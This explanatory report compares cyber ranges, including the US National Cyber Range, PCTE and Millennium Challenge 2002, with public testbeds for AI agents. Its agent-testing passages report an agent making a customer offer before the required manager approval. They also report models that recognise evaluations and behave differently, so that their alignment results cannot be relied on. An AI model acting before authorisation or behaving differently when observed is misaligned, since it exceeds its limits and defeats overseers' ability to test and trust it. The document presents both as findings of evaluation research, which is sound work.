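# Cyber ranges as precedents for large public testbeds for AI agents

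## What is a cyber range, and why compare one with a testbed for AI agents?

A cyber range is an isolated copy of computer networks where people and software can attack, defend and fail without harming real systems. Instruments record what happens on it. The name comes from military missile and firing ranges. Organizations use cyber ranges to test security products, train staff and run experiments, and governments have built them since the late 2000s. The best documented is the US National Cyber Range, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began. According to *Cyber Ranges*, an introductory leaflet from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a range may combine physical and virtual equipment, and it gives learners a legal place to practise.

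A cyber range is a kind of testbed, which is a lasting facility or software platform that can run many different tests. Testbeds for AI agents are newer. An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal, which acts over many steps without a person directing each one. For example, it may read a mailbox, look up a contract, change a schedule and write to a customer. To learn how an agent will behave in such a job, people need somewhere to watch it work before real customers depend on it. Cyber ranges are an earlier attempt to build such places, largely with public money.

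### An imitation company of 50 machines

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic for signs of an attack, would protect a small company. It builds an imitation of the company on a network of 50 machines, called nodes. Nearly all of them are virtual machines, which are software that behaves like separate computers, so one physical server can hold many. Thirty-eight nodes are office computers with browsers, word processors and mail programs. Five are servers that handle staff accounts, email, shared files, the internal website and printing. A router and a firewall connect the company to three nodes that stand in for the internet. The experimenters use one of the last two nodes to launch attacks and the other to store the traffic and the log files of every other node.

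Builders of real cyber ranges start from similar lists. *Emulytics™ at Sandia National Laboratories* (Urias, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2015) lists a server for accounts and a mail server as the usual minimum for a business network, then adds chat, a wiki, web servers and defensive tools.

The imitation internet takes more work. A range normally has no connection to the real internet, because a stray attack could damage live networks, so the range itself has to supply everything an office worker would reach online. *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* (Braje, 2016) describes how engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded US research centre, copied pages from tens of thousands of websites and served them from the range's own machines. They could not copy Gmail, because Google does not share its software, so they installed an open-source mail program in its place and modelled how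 people use it. The resulting traffic does not exactly match Gmail's, but Braje judged that in most scenarios the interactions matter more than an exact match.

The company also needs staff. Each of the 38 desks gets a virtual employee through user emulation, which is software that imitates people's ordinary activity on a network. In Lincoln Laboratory's program, LARIAT, virtual users write documents, email each other and browse the web in real applications. A virtual user can therefore open a malicious link and give an attacker a foothold, which is impossible with a generator that only sends packets of data over the network. But each virtual user needs a complete operating system, so the same hardware produces less traffic than it would with a packet generator.

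Ordinary traffic changes what a test finds, because detectors often mistake it for an attack. In an invented example, the virtual employees open 100,000 connections in a day and the attacker opens ten. The detector flags all ten attacks, but also flags one in a thousand of the ordinary connections, so the defenders receive 110 alarms, of which 100 are false. Without the virtual employees, the same detector would raise only the ten correct alarms and appear perfect.

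An event is one planned test, exercise or rehearsal on a range, including everything from design to clean-up. The event that tests the detector begins with a written description of the network, which software checks for errors and turns into running machines. The virtual employees start work. The attacker emails a malicious attachment, a virtual employee opens it, and the attacker tries to reach the file server from that employee's computer. The recorder logs the time of every step and alarm. Sanitization then returns the equipment to a known clean state. For virtual machines, this can be as simple as discarding the used copies and starting new ones from stored images. The laboratory can then run the same scenario again with the detector switched off, or with a more patient attacker.

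### Why not use the live network, or a model?

The 50 machines are emulated, which means they run real operating systems and programs. A simulation is an abstract model of a network that runs no real software. In a simulated company, each computer might be a row in a table, and an attack might be a rule that changes some rows from "clean" to "infected". Such a model is fast and easy to scale up, but it contains only the weaknesses its programmers thought to include. Urias and colleagues add that analysts often have to write and validate new code for the devices they simulate, and that this code is sometimes buggy.

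Many ranges mix the methods. Sandia's platform, for instance, can combine physical devices, tens of thousands of emulated computers and simulated parts in one experiment. The meanings of "emulation" and "simulation" also vary between sources. A NIST guide, as *A next-generation platform for Cyber Range-as-a-Service* (2021) summarizes it, uses "simulation range" for ranges that run on virtual instances, even though virtual machines can run real software.

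Hwang and Bush (2015), in *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges*, borrow terms from biology to place ranges among the alternatives. Work on the live network is *in situ*, computer simulation is *in silico*, and a range is *in vitro*: closer to reality than a model, and easier to control and repeat than a live system. They list three conditions that can rule out the live network:

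- Testers cannot reliably get access to it.
- Nobody can accept the risk of side effects, as with critical infrastructure or one-of-a-kind equipment.
- The system is too complex for anyone to isolate a single cause or record what happens properly.

Urias and colleagues observe that even when owners allow work on an operational system, analysts have to keep to the most harmless kinds of work. To test the detector on a working business, the laboratory would have to wait for a real attack or launch one itself.

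How much a range gives up in exchange depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the real system in the respects that matter to the test. A range needs a faithful copy of the office printers to test an attack that spreads through them, but not to test a mail filter. Poor fidelity often produces test artefacts, which are features that exist only because the environment is artificial. They can reveal that it is a test or distort the result. For example, range software usually creates staff accounts in bulk, and an attentive intruder may notice if all 38 employees joined the company in the same minute and none has any old mail.

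### Red, blue and gray

Cyber ranges borrow their team names from military exercises. Red attacks and blue defends. Gray covers the neutral users and networks around them, which in the example are the virtual employees and the imitation internet. The people or software playing the adversary are also called the opposing force. A white team of organizers often designs the scenario and sets the rules. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020) found that the most common arrangement was red and blue alone, at 67%, compared with 9% for red, blue and gray together. The 9% figure may understate how common neutral activity is, because software can generate it on a range that has no gray team.

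The same simulated company can be used for testing and for training. A test range shows whether a system holds up, so the laboratory keeps the people and the attack as constant as it can and changes the detector. In training, the detector stays the same and different teams of defenders take turns, because the aim is to see whether people perform. Hwang and Bush point out that the two uses need similar environments and could share them. The National Cyber Range's successor serves both uses. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* page gives its mission as testing, workforce training and mission rehearsal.

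Different purposes can still require different designs. For a training exercise, Sandia's engineers planted machines with known weaknesses at the edge of the company network, because the red team had limited time and needed stepping stones. That made sense for training, but in a test of how well the company keeps intruders out, the same machines would make the defences look worse than they are.

A test result also depends on who attacked. Hwang and Bush argue that an assessment can establish only that a system is secure against a particular category of threat, not that it is secure in general. Experienced testers with months of prior access can stand in for a hostile state. Junior engineers who first see the network on the day of the test stand in for a nuisance attacker, who is much easier to withstand.

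### Putting an AI agent at one of the desks

An AI agent could take the place of one virtual employee, with a mailbox, access to the file server and a day's work to do. The laboratory would want to know whether the agent does the job and whether it does anything it should not. As with the detector, this test needs an environment realistic enough that behaviour there predicts behaviour outside, but also sealed, repeatable and easy to reset.

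A sandbox is the technical boundary that limits what software under test can reach. One definition in NIST's *Sandbox* glossary entry describes a restricted environment in which software can use only the resources it is authorized to use. In the example, the sandbox is whatever stops the agent's email from reaching a real customer, and the range is the company inside that boundary. Many writers use the word more loosely. NIST's *cyber range* entry calls the range itself a sandbox, and *AI Sandboxes* (2026) extends the term to the whole instrumented environment, including its monitors and means of intervention. In Section 1534 of the FY2026 NDAA, the US defence authorization act, the word means an isolated computing environment where staff of any skill level can try out AI tools.

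Researchers already use simulated companies to test agents on office work. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes one of the best known, TheAgentCompany, which simulates a small software firm. It runs real programs for code hosting, project management, chat and file storage, and language models play the other employees. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) explains that such a company is kept self-contained so that changes on the live web cannot confound the results. Cyber ranges stay off the internet mainly for safety, but they gain the same benefit.

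Testbeds for AI agents are also often criticized for a lack of fidelity. *WorkWorlds* (2026) objects that the company in TheAgentCompany, like the one in a similar benchmark, has only the systems and data that the tasks need. It lacks a real firm's history of past operations, and its employees do not each have their own view of the business.

Repeatability is harder with agents than with a detector, because the same agent can act differently on identical days. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 100 simulated workdays in imitation organizations. The agent holds one of 60 occupations, and language models play its colleagues. Simulated time advances only when the agent acts, by 30 seconds a turn, so a slow computer cannot cause a missed deadline. Scripted events happen at set times or in response to the agent, and the researchers discard any run in which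 those events did not occur as written. Runs with the same script still differ, because the simulated colleagues choose most of their own words.

The best agent completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% in all three. In one task it worked for a broadcaster and had to wait for the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. It waited in one run and made the offer too early in the other two. A tester who ran this task once would have had one chance in three of seeing nothing wrong. Small changes in method can also have a large effect on the outcome, as the UK AI Security Institute recalled from earlier exercises in a report on joint testing by several governments.

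It is much less certain that good conduct in an imitation company predicts good conduct in a real one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what they do reliably on real tasks. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Unlike intrusion detectors, some models also recognize that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. The Singapore Consensus cites tests of Claude 4.6 in which the evaluation group Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness that the group could not treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

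### What the precedent might teach

Anyone planning a public testbed for AI agents can learn from cyber ranges about four practical matters: cost, realism, access and upkeep. Braje called ranges scarce and expensive, and much of the expense is staff, who maintain the hardware and reconfigure the network for each event. On realism, planners can learn which features builders chose to copy and whether anyone checked the copy against the original. Access covers who may book a range, who pays, accreditation (official approval to use a range at a given secrecy level, or to rely on a model for a given test) and federation (linking separately owned ranges so that one event can use several). Upkeep begins early; the Lincoln engineers had to keep collecting new web pages because their copies went stale. A testbed for agents also becomes outdated through saturation, when a test no longer separates models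 because the best ones pass it.

The comparison is an argument from analogy: cyber ranges and agent testbeds share engineering demands, so the expenses and failures those demands caused on ranges will probably recur on testbeds. The argument is weak where problems on ranges had other causes, such as military secrecy, and it offers little guidance on test subjects that can recognize a test. Evaluators have since put AI agents into cyber ranges, and evidence from those tests is needed to determine how far the analogy holds.

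## How was the National Cyber Range built, and how does it run a test?

The National Cyber Range grew out of the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a largely secret programme that George W. Bush's administration began in 2008 to defend American networks and prepare to attack those of adversaries. The initiative required a dedicated testbed for checking security systems and sharing research data, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. Congress gave the job to DARPA. A defence official quoted in *Cyberwarfare* (Weinberger, 2008) said the agency had received a direct order from Congress only once before, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

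### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted to replace ranges that took months to prepare. In 2009, its programme manager, VanPutte, described their faults in *The Future of Cyber Experimentation and Testing*. Staff configured every machine by hand or with scripts. A range ran one test at a time, at one secrecy level, on a rigid schedule set months ahead. Some customers had to modify their systems to work on the range, so their results applied to versions they didn't intend to use.

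DARPA announced six goals in May 2008, which Weinberger reprinted. The range had to:

- assess security tools without bias, in numbers as well as in words;
- replicate large, mixed military networks together with their users;
- run several independent experiments at once on the same equipment;
- support realistic tests at the scale of the internet or of the Global Information Grid, the Pentagon's worldwide network;
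- produce new ways of testing;
- let researchers apply the scientific method to cyber testing.

A request for proposals followed within days and put figures on some of this. *Pentagon Wants Cyberwar Range* (Shachtman, 2008) reported that contractors had to be able to turn the government's network diagrams and configuration files into a 10,000-node test in under two hours. They also had to supply an opposing force as capable as a hostile state's and include satellite links, radar, drones and internet cafés. According to Computerwoche's *Pentagon building Internet simulator to practice cyberwar*, the range had to run several tests at once, at classification levels from unclassified up to special access programmes, whose secrets have extra restrictions.

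The request was especially ambitious about simulating users. DARPA's "replicants" had to work a keyboard and mouse, run all the common desktop programs, log in with military smart cards and interact with one another without a script. They also had to change their behaviour when the network came under attack or the military raised its alert level. DARPA required human-level behaviour on 80% of events, apparently meaning things that happen on the network rather than whole tests. That figure means little without an agreed way to score it.

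According to VanPutte's slides, testers would also be able to speed up the clock to get results sooner, or slow it down to analyse what was happening. Virtual machines would imitate different kinds of processor chip, and researchers could replace the internet's basic protocols with new ones.

### Seven designs, two prototypes, one range

In January 2009 DARPA gave design contracts to seven organizations: BAE Systems, General Dynamics, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Science Applications International Corporation and SPARTA. Each led a team of businesses, universities and federal laboratories and had eight months to produce detailed engineering plans, according to a DARPA (2009) press release. SPARTA's team included Microsoft, Hewlett Packard and the people behind DETERlab, an existing testbed for security research, according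 to their institute, ISI.

DARPA then paid two of the seven, Johns Hopkins APL and Lockheed Martin, to build competing prototypes, starting in January 2010 (Johns Hopkins APL, *APL Receives $24.7 Million to Build Prototype Cyber Range*). Lockheed Martin named its version the Flexible Adaptive Cyber Technology Range (Lockheed Martin, 2010).

By then some of the intended users were losing patience. A senior official complained that DARPA's plan would take six to seven years, according to *Darpa Taking Fire for Its Cyberwar Range* (2010), and the Navy, the Air Force and the National Security Agency were pursuing their own ranges. The same cybersecurity initiative had already produced another range much faster. The Marine Corps has operated that range in Stafford, Virginia, since 2009 to train network defenders and test new tools, according to *Cyber Workforce Development*, a Defense Department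 page. DARPA probably took longer because it was trying to automate work that other ranges did by hand.

DARPA's own schedule was shorter than the complaint suggested. VanPutte had allowed up to 15 months for the prototypes and up to 24 more for building the full range, which put completion at the end of 2012 at the latest. In January 2011, *US cyberwar firing range to demo by July* (Page, 2011) reported that a demonstration was six months away. As of that June, DARPA planned to choose one prototype and have its builder operate it for a year, according to *Virtual firing range in cyberspace* (2011), a Reuters report in Dawn.

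That year of beta operation ended in November 2012, after seven large experiments for several defence organizations, as DARPA announced in *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012). A month earlier, DARPA had transferred the range to the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees test ranges. Lockheed Martin's prototype had evidently won, since the equipment stood on the company's premises in Orlando, Florida. GovCon Wire described the equipment as a mix of government-owned and Lockheed-owned hardware and software.

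### What DARPA promised and what it delivered

Three years after the transfer, the range's director presented *The National Cyber Range* (Christensen, 2015) at an engineering conference. The presentation is a good guide to the services his staff could offer, though he was also recruiting customers. The table compares the services he described with DARPA's plans.

| Feature | DARPA's plans, 2008–2009 | The range in 2015 |
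|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 10,000 nodes; research at internet scale | About 40,000 virtual nodes |
| Set-up time | Under two hours for 10,000 nodes | "Hours or days", down from weeks or months |
| Secrecy | Simultaneous tests, from unclassified to special access programmes | Up to four simultaneous events, as high as Top Secret / Sensitive Compartmented Information |
| Virtual users | Human-level behaviour on 80% of events | Custom traffic generation, with no score given |
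| Clock | Faster or slower than real time | Not among the listed capabilities |
| Purpose | Research on radical new ideas | Testing, training and experiments for the Defense Department |

The range reached 40,000 nodes, four times its 10,000-node target but far fewer than the internet has. "Hours or days" is too vague to compare with a two-hour limit.

The range's managers also listed fewer problems over time. VanPutte's 2009 table had eight "hard" challenges, including realistic traffic, scientific measurement and control over test time. *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range*, by the range's deputy director (Tamburello, 2016), listed four "DARPA hard problems": separating secrecy levels, emulating networks rapidly, automating the work, and sanitization. Solving these helps a range run more events safely. Realistic traffic and scientific measurement, which determine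 whether the results are credible, were no longer on the list. The range does generate traffic and collect data, so their absence does not prove that the engineers failed at them. But it is easier to show a customer that a network was ready on time than that its virtual employees behaved like real ones.

The range's purpose changed with its owner. VanPutte had distinguished research ranges, where people try out unstable prototypes, from operational ranges, where they check finished products against requirements and train staff on current equipment. DARPA intended to build a research range. The Center's job, in Christensen's words, was "operationalizing" it for the department's testers, trainers and experimenters. Its listed services still included research, along with product evaluation, malware analysis, mission rehearsal and several kinds of formal acceptance test.

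### Planning an event

Suppose a military office wants to know whether the intrusion detector from the imitation company would protect one of its own networks, which has 2,000 machines. The office contacts the Center, which assigns a test director and puts the event on the range's schedule. Christensen divides the work that follows into five stages:

1. In planning, the office and the range staff discuss what the office needs to find out and write down how people use the network.
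2. In design, they settle the goals, the assumptions, the layout of the network and the data to collect.
3. In development, the staff build the network and check it, and the red team prepares its attacks.
4. In execution, they run the tests, look at the results and adapt the later runs if necessary.
5. In completion, they analyse the data, write the report and discuss a possible next event.

Range staff also recommend a low-cost exercise, called a cyber table top, before anyone builds a network. People who know the system and people who know how to attack it talk through a war game. They sort the possible threats into those they must test because the mission is at risk, those that need more analysis, and those they can leave out because the risk is low. For the detector, they might decide to test a malicious email that leads to the file server and leave out an attack on the printers.

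Customers choose how much of the work to do themselves. At one extreme, the range staff help define the test and then do everything else, with occasional customer reviews. At the other, the staff hand over a verified network and return at the end to sanitize it. In Tamburello's experience, customers need testing "as a service", because few offices have the specialists in networks, software, attack and defence that an event requires. Christensen called the workforce the range's most valuable resource.

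### From specification to clean-up

Once the plan is ready, software does much of the work of building the network. Christensen describes a cycle of six steps, which would go like this for the detector:

1. The team describes the test from end to end in a specification tool, including the 2,000 machines, the connections between them and the data to record.
2. Allocation software works out which equipment the test needs and reserves it from a pool that all events share.
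3. Provisioning software wires that equipment into the right layout, so nobody has to move cables by hand.
4. Configuration tools, which the staff call ACORN, set up the operating systems, the office programs and the detector. Other tools check that the finished network is correct.
5. The team runs the test and records the traffic and the alarms.
6. Sanitization software cleans the equipment and returns it to the pool.

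Failing to clean equipment properly at the sixth step can ruin someone else's test. At a military cyber range in Texas, contamination from uncleaned equipment spoiled expensive tests several times, according to Aviation Week's *Whatever Happened to Darpa's Cyber Range?*.

After a test, the National Cyber Range has to clean its physical computers as well as discard the virtual machines, because the hardware may have run unfamiliar malware or held top secret data, and the next customer may have no right to see any of it. A DARPA spokesman told Reuters that the plan was to reset the whole system and purge all data from memory, hard drives and storage devices. The customer's results are either stored or purged.

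The range's managers say they can reuse equipment even after exposure to the most malicious and sophisticated "uncharacterized" code, meaning code that nobody has yet analysed. This is a strong claim, because staff cannot search for code they would not recognize and so have to wipe or replace everything that could hold it.

Christensen credits automation with cutting timelines from weeks or months to hours or days. Automation also reduces human error and makes a test easier to repeat. The time saving is plausible for building and cleaning a network, which software can do, but much less plausible for the whole event, because people still have to agree on the question, prepare the attacks and interpret the data.

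The number of events gives a rough check on set-up time. A National Cyber Range (2017) briefing lists 58 events scheduled or run in the 2016 fiscal year. The range operated for only about ten and a half months of that year because of a pause for new hardware. With four test beds in use, each event could have occupied one of them for about three weeks on average. A typical event therefore can't have needed months of set-up, but this estimate is too rough to show whether set-up took three hours or several days. Some of the saving also comes from reusing parts of earlier networks, which Tamburello lists among the range's main sources of efficiency.

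### Keeping secret events apart

Older ranges usually treated everything on the system as if it were as secret as the most secret thing there. This is simple but wasteful, because one top secret test can take over the whole range and make an unclassified test wait until it finishes.

The National Cyber Range uses an architecture called Multiple Independent Levels of Security. Each test bed is separate from the others and has its own secrecy level, so one customer can rehearse a top secret mission while another evaluates a commercial product. The Defense Intelligence Agency accredited the range for work up to Top Secret / Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that covers intelligence sources and methods. The Orlando site is a SCIF, a secure facility for handling such information. Each test suite there has two test rooms and a conference room, and the site can host at least two events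 at once. Other customers connect remotely over secure military networks.

*A Secure Architecture for the Range-Level Command and Control System* (Rosenstein and Corvese, 2012) is the most detailed public account of how to keep experiments separate. It describes the software that controlled APL's losing prototype, and Lockheed's design may have differed. Each experiment on APL's range had a "container", a group of physical machines reserved for it. A software-controlled switch made and broke the physical connections between machines, so machines in different experiments had no direct connection through which data could leak.

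The designers assumed that attackers had already taken over every container, a sensible assumption for a range that runs malware on purpose. A container could send requests to the control system only through a guard, a filter that allowed only a few specific kinds of message. The software that directed an experiment was inside that experiment's container, and the range destroyed both when the experiment ended.

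When an experiment needs ten more machines, a program called the Range Controller receives the request and checks whether it makes sense. A second program, the Transaction System, turns the request into a list of small steps by filling in a fixed template that already contains the necessary security checks. A third, the Action Processor, carries out the steps in order, and it is the only program that can change the wiring. No single program can start, plan and execute a change, so an attacker who took over one of them could not use it alone to connect two experiments. Short, separate steps also made the code easier for security officials to review.

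Rosenstein and Corvese acknowledged that range staff with enough access could have caused a leak. Automatic checks across containers would detect the leak, but the same staff could also alter the logs.

Secrecy slows engineers down, so they do some development work at the unclassified Range Support Center, a replica of the range that is also in Orlando. They can build and debug a network there without occupying a classified test bed. By 2017 the managers were also using the center for extra capacity, along with a classified development environment and a stand-alone test environment.

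### What a node count leaves out

In 2015 the range could hold about 40,000 "high-fidelity" virtual nodes and run four events at once. It still had four test beds in October 2016, during the pause for new hardware. According to the 2017 briefing, the upgrade doubled the number of test beds, which makes eight, and gave the range five times as much computing equipment and three times as much storage. The briefing mentions only "thousands" of virtual nodes, but the number would have reached about 200,000 if it had grown in proportion to the computing equipment.

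Such figures describe the equipment's capacity. A customer also needs to know, among other things, how much each node does, because the same servers may hold 40,000 bare virtual machines but only a fraction as many office computers with virtual employees at work.

The number of nodes available to an event depends on how many other events share the range. Four events that shared 40,000 nodes equally would have 10,000 each. An event can also run out of storage before it runs out of computing capacity. After the upgrade, the range had 40% less storage per unit of computing equipment than before, which matters for an event that records all its traffic.

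A large network also isn't necessarily a varied one. Engineers can easily produce 40,000 identical office computers by copying one image, but a tester may learn little from them that 400 would not show. The 2017 briefing describes a project to emulate the data buses that connect instruments inside an aircraft. These buses do not use internet protocols, and some attacks on them are too dangerous to try on a real plane, especially in flight. A useful copy might need only a few dozen nodes, but engineers would have to reproduce the timing and messages accurately. The briefing calls checking such a copy "essential".

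Large events can reveal faults that, as Christensen points out, appear only at scale, such as when a design that works for a hundred users fails under the expected load. Offices usually discover such faults very late, when they are expensive to repair. For the detector, though, 2,000 nodes would be enough, because that is the size of the network it has to protect.

### From Orlando to a complex of ranges

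The original range is now part of the National Cyber Range Complex, which the Test Resource Management Center describes as several facilities joined by a secure network. Besides Orlando, the complex has sites at Charleston in South Carolina, Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland.

Ward (2021), in *National Cyber Ranges*, described the Charleston site when it was new. Half of the site is a SCIF, where the events run. It has the same main features as Orlando: automated set-up, complete sanitization between exercises and an architecture that keeps different customers' events apart. Its typical uses range from assessing vulnerabilities to training military cyber teams, so Charleston looks more like additional general capacity than a specialized laboratory.

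The other two sites are on bases at Eglin, where the Air Force tests weapons, and Patuxent River, where the Navy tests aircraft. Patuxent River is also home to the Naval Air Systems Command, the range's partner in the project to emulate aircraft data buses.

This expansion seems to conflict with one of Tamburello's ten lessons, that good connections make a range's location irrelevant. His evidence was that the Center had remotely supported major exercises with thousands of users and thousands of nodes. Remote access works well when everything in the test is software, but less well when the test includes a radio, a weapon or part of an aircraft, which somebody has to bring to the range or connect from wherever it is. A site next to the people who own such equipment can save them the trip. Each new site also adds secure rooms, which a faster network cannot provide.

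## How do military training ranges work?

Cyber ranges that armed forces build specifically for training follow an older model, the mock battlefield. Soldiers fight an opposing force based there permanently, on ground full of instruments, and then review the battle. The National Cyber Range, which began as a research project, does not follow this model.

### The National Training Center

The US Army announced in August 1979 that it would put its National Training Center on 642,000 acres at Fort Irwin, California. The Army had held mock battles for decades, but umpires decided who won, and according to the U.S. Army's *30 years of training excellence* their subjective rulings made the fighting unrealistic. Longer-range weapons and faster units also needed more room than most home bases had.

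At Fort Irwin, lasers took over much of the umpires' work. Each weapon fires a coded beam, and receivers on soldiers and vehicles signal a "kill" when hit by a weapon capable of one. The National Training Center's rules for visiting units (2023) bar anyone whose laser equipment has failed, unless a commander makes an exception.

The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment is the permanent opposing force. Its soldiers typically spend more than 200 days a year training in the field, so they know the ground far better than visiting units. Army Times' *New challenges await units at the National Training Center* (2022) reported that the regiment was making more use of simulated attack drones, after two decades in which visiting units had mostly faced roadside bombs and hasty ambushes.

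Every company in the exercise has at least one trained observer. Observers watch the planning and rehearsals as well as the battle, rule on engagements, and report to a feedback facility that helps prepare the reviews. A unit that lost a fight can therefore trace the loss to, say, an order that nobody rehearsed.

Even here, the battlefield is partly artificial. The opposing force may not capture the contractors who bring supplies from the rear, and those contractors normally drive only during two three-hour periods a day. The opposing force also may not tamper with vehicles that carry signals-intelligence equipment. Many such rules exist for safety and secrecy, but a commander could not rely on them in a war.

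The opposing commander also has limited freedom. At a Department of Defense press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Major General Dean Cash, who had run the centre, said that individual soldiers in the opposing force can act freely, but their commander has to create the conditions that the visiting unit came to train in.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

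That limit does little harm in practice exercises, but it matters much more when the aim is to learn whether a plan would defeat a real enemy, as it was in Millennium Challenge 2002.

The US Joint Forces Command ran this experiment from 24 July to 15 August 2002 with 13,500 troops, nine live sites and 42 linked computer simulations. It cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The command was testing "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars faster through better intelligence and coordinated military, diplomatic and economic pressure. In the scenario, set in 2007, the American side (Blue) faced a rogue commander in an unstable Middle Eastern country (Red).

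Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue commander. He knew Blue could intercept his communications, so he sent sensitive messages by courier and had airfield towers signal to pilots with lights. When Blue issued an ultimatum, he concluded that an attack was coming and struck first with aircraft, ships and missiles, sinking much of the Blue fleet.

The controllers then counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper described what happened next in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. He wrote that the controllers had based their count on the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on. He also listed many other limits on Red, with the reasons he was given, including these:

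| Limit on Red | Controllers' reason |
|---|---|
| No attacks on Blue forces travelling to the region before the start | Blue could not revise its orders during that interval |
| No major attacks between 9 pm and 9 am, except in response to Blue | Too few staff to run the simulations around the clock |
| No shooting down of a Blue transport aircraft | The computer handling Blue's deployment had too little memory to change the run |
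| No chemical weapons | They did not suit the rogue commander's character; later, Blue's response would have been too secret for the exercise |
| From 29 July, orders to Red's forces that bypassed Van Riper | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings, and the simulation had to match the live troops' schedule |
| Surrender of two of four disputed islands | Blue lacked the strength to take all four, and the controllers wanted it to concentrate on the other two |

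Red's controllers received one message with a plan to switch on Red's air-defence radars and "absorb" the strikes expected from Blue. Later, Blue could not find the Red commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper concluded that the outcome had been "preordained" from 31 July at the latest. He thought the event could count as a training exercise, but not as evidence for the concepts.

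General Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, denied that anyone had fixed the result. He told reporters that many of the limits were necessary because the exercise used live troops. The Air Force could spare its C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. A real commander facing chemical weapons would have waited or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had neither the time nor the land for that.

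He also had a good explanation for part of the fleet's defeat. The live ships had to stay in approved lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match them. This put the fleet within easy reach of Red, whereas the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. Staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they had started attacking commercial traffic. The sinking was partly an artefact of the test, so it wasn't a fair forecast of a real battle.

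Kernan's reasons explain why the controllers intervened, but the later battles still aren't evidence of how a real enemy would fight. They can support narrower findings, such as how well communications equipment worked, because a scripted enemy is good enough for testing that. For example, the Blue commander planned an assault with more than 400 people while flying across the country, and lost contact for only about 15 minutes.

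The most useful result about the concepts came while Red could still surprise Blue. Cash said that Blue's new intelligence method, which was supposed to warn of such attacks, had "obviously" failed, because Blue's staff did not see the first strike coming. His own team, which could see both sides, knew about it in advance. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nevertheless called the event the command's most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts so far.

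Kernan said he would prefer to try out many such concepts in simulation, where staff can stop, reset and repeat a run without wasting the troops' time. Cyber ranges offer much the same advantage because a network of virtual machines has no 36-hour limit, though they still need someone to play the enemy.

### Why Cyber Command needed more than exercises

In 2012 the Pentagon planned 133 teams, with nearly 6,200 people, to attack and defend networks under US Cyber Command. According to *DOD Training* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, each team has to recertify every two years, or sooner if half its members leave. To earn the best training rating, a team must also complete an evaluated exercise or operation every 12 months.

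The National Cyber Range listed 58 events in the 2016 fiscal year, and it served testers as well as trainees. A facility of that size could hardly have supported 133 teams that each needed practice and then an evaluation every year, even though a large event can train several teams at once and Cyber Command accepted some real operations in place of exercises.

Cyber teams had no central place to train comparable to Fort Irwin, which Army brigades used, until the Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE), according to DefenseScoop's *New contract will enable faster capability insertion for military cyber training*. "Persistent" means the environment stays available between exercises. The programme followed a 2015 Pentagon study of cyber ranges and an order from Congress in the 2016 defence authorization act. U.S. Army budget papers show that the programme's planners intended from early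 on to include an opposing force and tools for managing events.

The Army buys and develops the Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE) for all the services. For fiscal 2020, it planned to extend PCTE to U.S. Army National Guard and Reserve teams, along with those of the other services. Guard and Reserve members generally train one weekend a month and two weeks a year, so a long trip to a range uses up much of their training time.

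### How PCTE works

Team members log in from anywhere in the world. They can take individual training, practise as a team or rehearse a mission. Units have been able to design their own events since the first version, and they usually need little help from the programme office.

Suppose a defensive team wants to practise finding an intruder in the 50-machine imitation company from the first section, and another unit has already built a similar one. The team copies that network, changes the firewall, adds a stolen password and runs the exercise that afternoon. Next month, a third unit can start from the improved version. The programme office encourages this reuse because it saves units from building the same thing twice.

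Officials told DefenseScoop that they could replicate a real network one for one, including industrial control systems. They can connect PCTE to outside ranges for equipment they cannot virtualise, though units may then need the programme office's help.

A range that copies every machine on a network may still not realistically reproduce how people use it. The same officials wanted to add more system administrators' activity and remote connections, because the existing traffic was mainly ordinary office work such as sending emails and moving files. This could matter a great deal in training, because intruders often pose as administrators, and a team can spot one too easily if no genuine administrators are working on the network.

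The programme office delivers PCTE in increments. GAO reported in 2019 that the first usable capability was due that year. The office then released major versions with smaller updates in between, which officials compared to updates of a phone's operating system. Version 4.0 added tools that make it easier to build training and manage the platform. The office initially relied heavily on flexible agreements outside the usual procurement rules, and the Army later awarded a longer-term contract.

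Cyber Command also uses PCTE for Cyber Flag, a recurring exercise that trains all its types of team. *PEO STRI's Persistent Cyber Training Environment Utilized During Cyber Flag 2022 Exercise* (Ryan, 2022) describes the 2022 exercise, which ran from 20 July to 12 August. Some participants gathered at a Cyber Command facility in Columbia, Maryland, and others joined remotely from five countries across nine time zones. The exercise is good evidence that people can share PCTE over long distances, but weaker evidence for everyday use, because organizers of a scheduled exercise can prepare the network and have support staff standing by.

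### What the auditors and testers found

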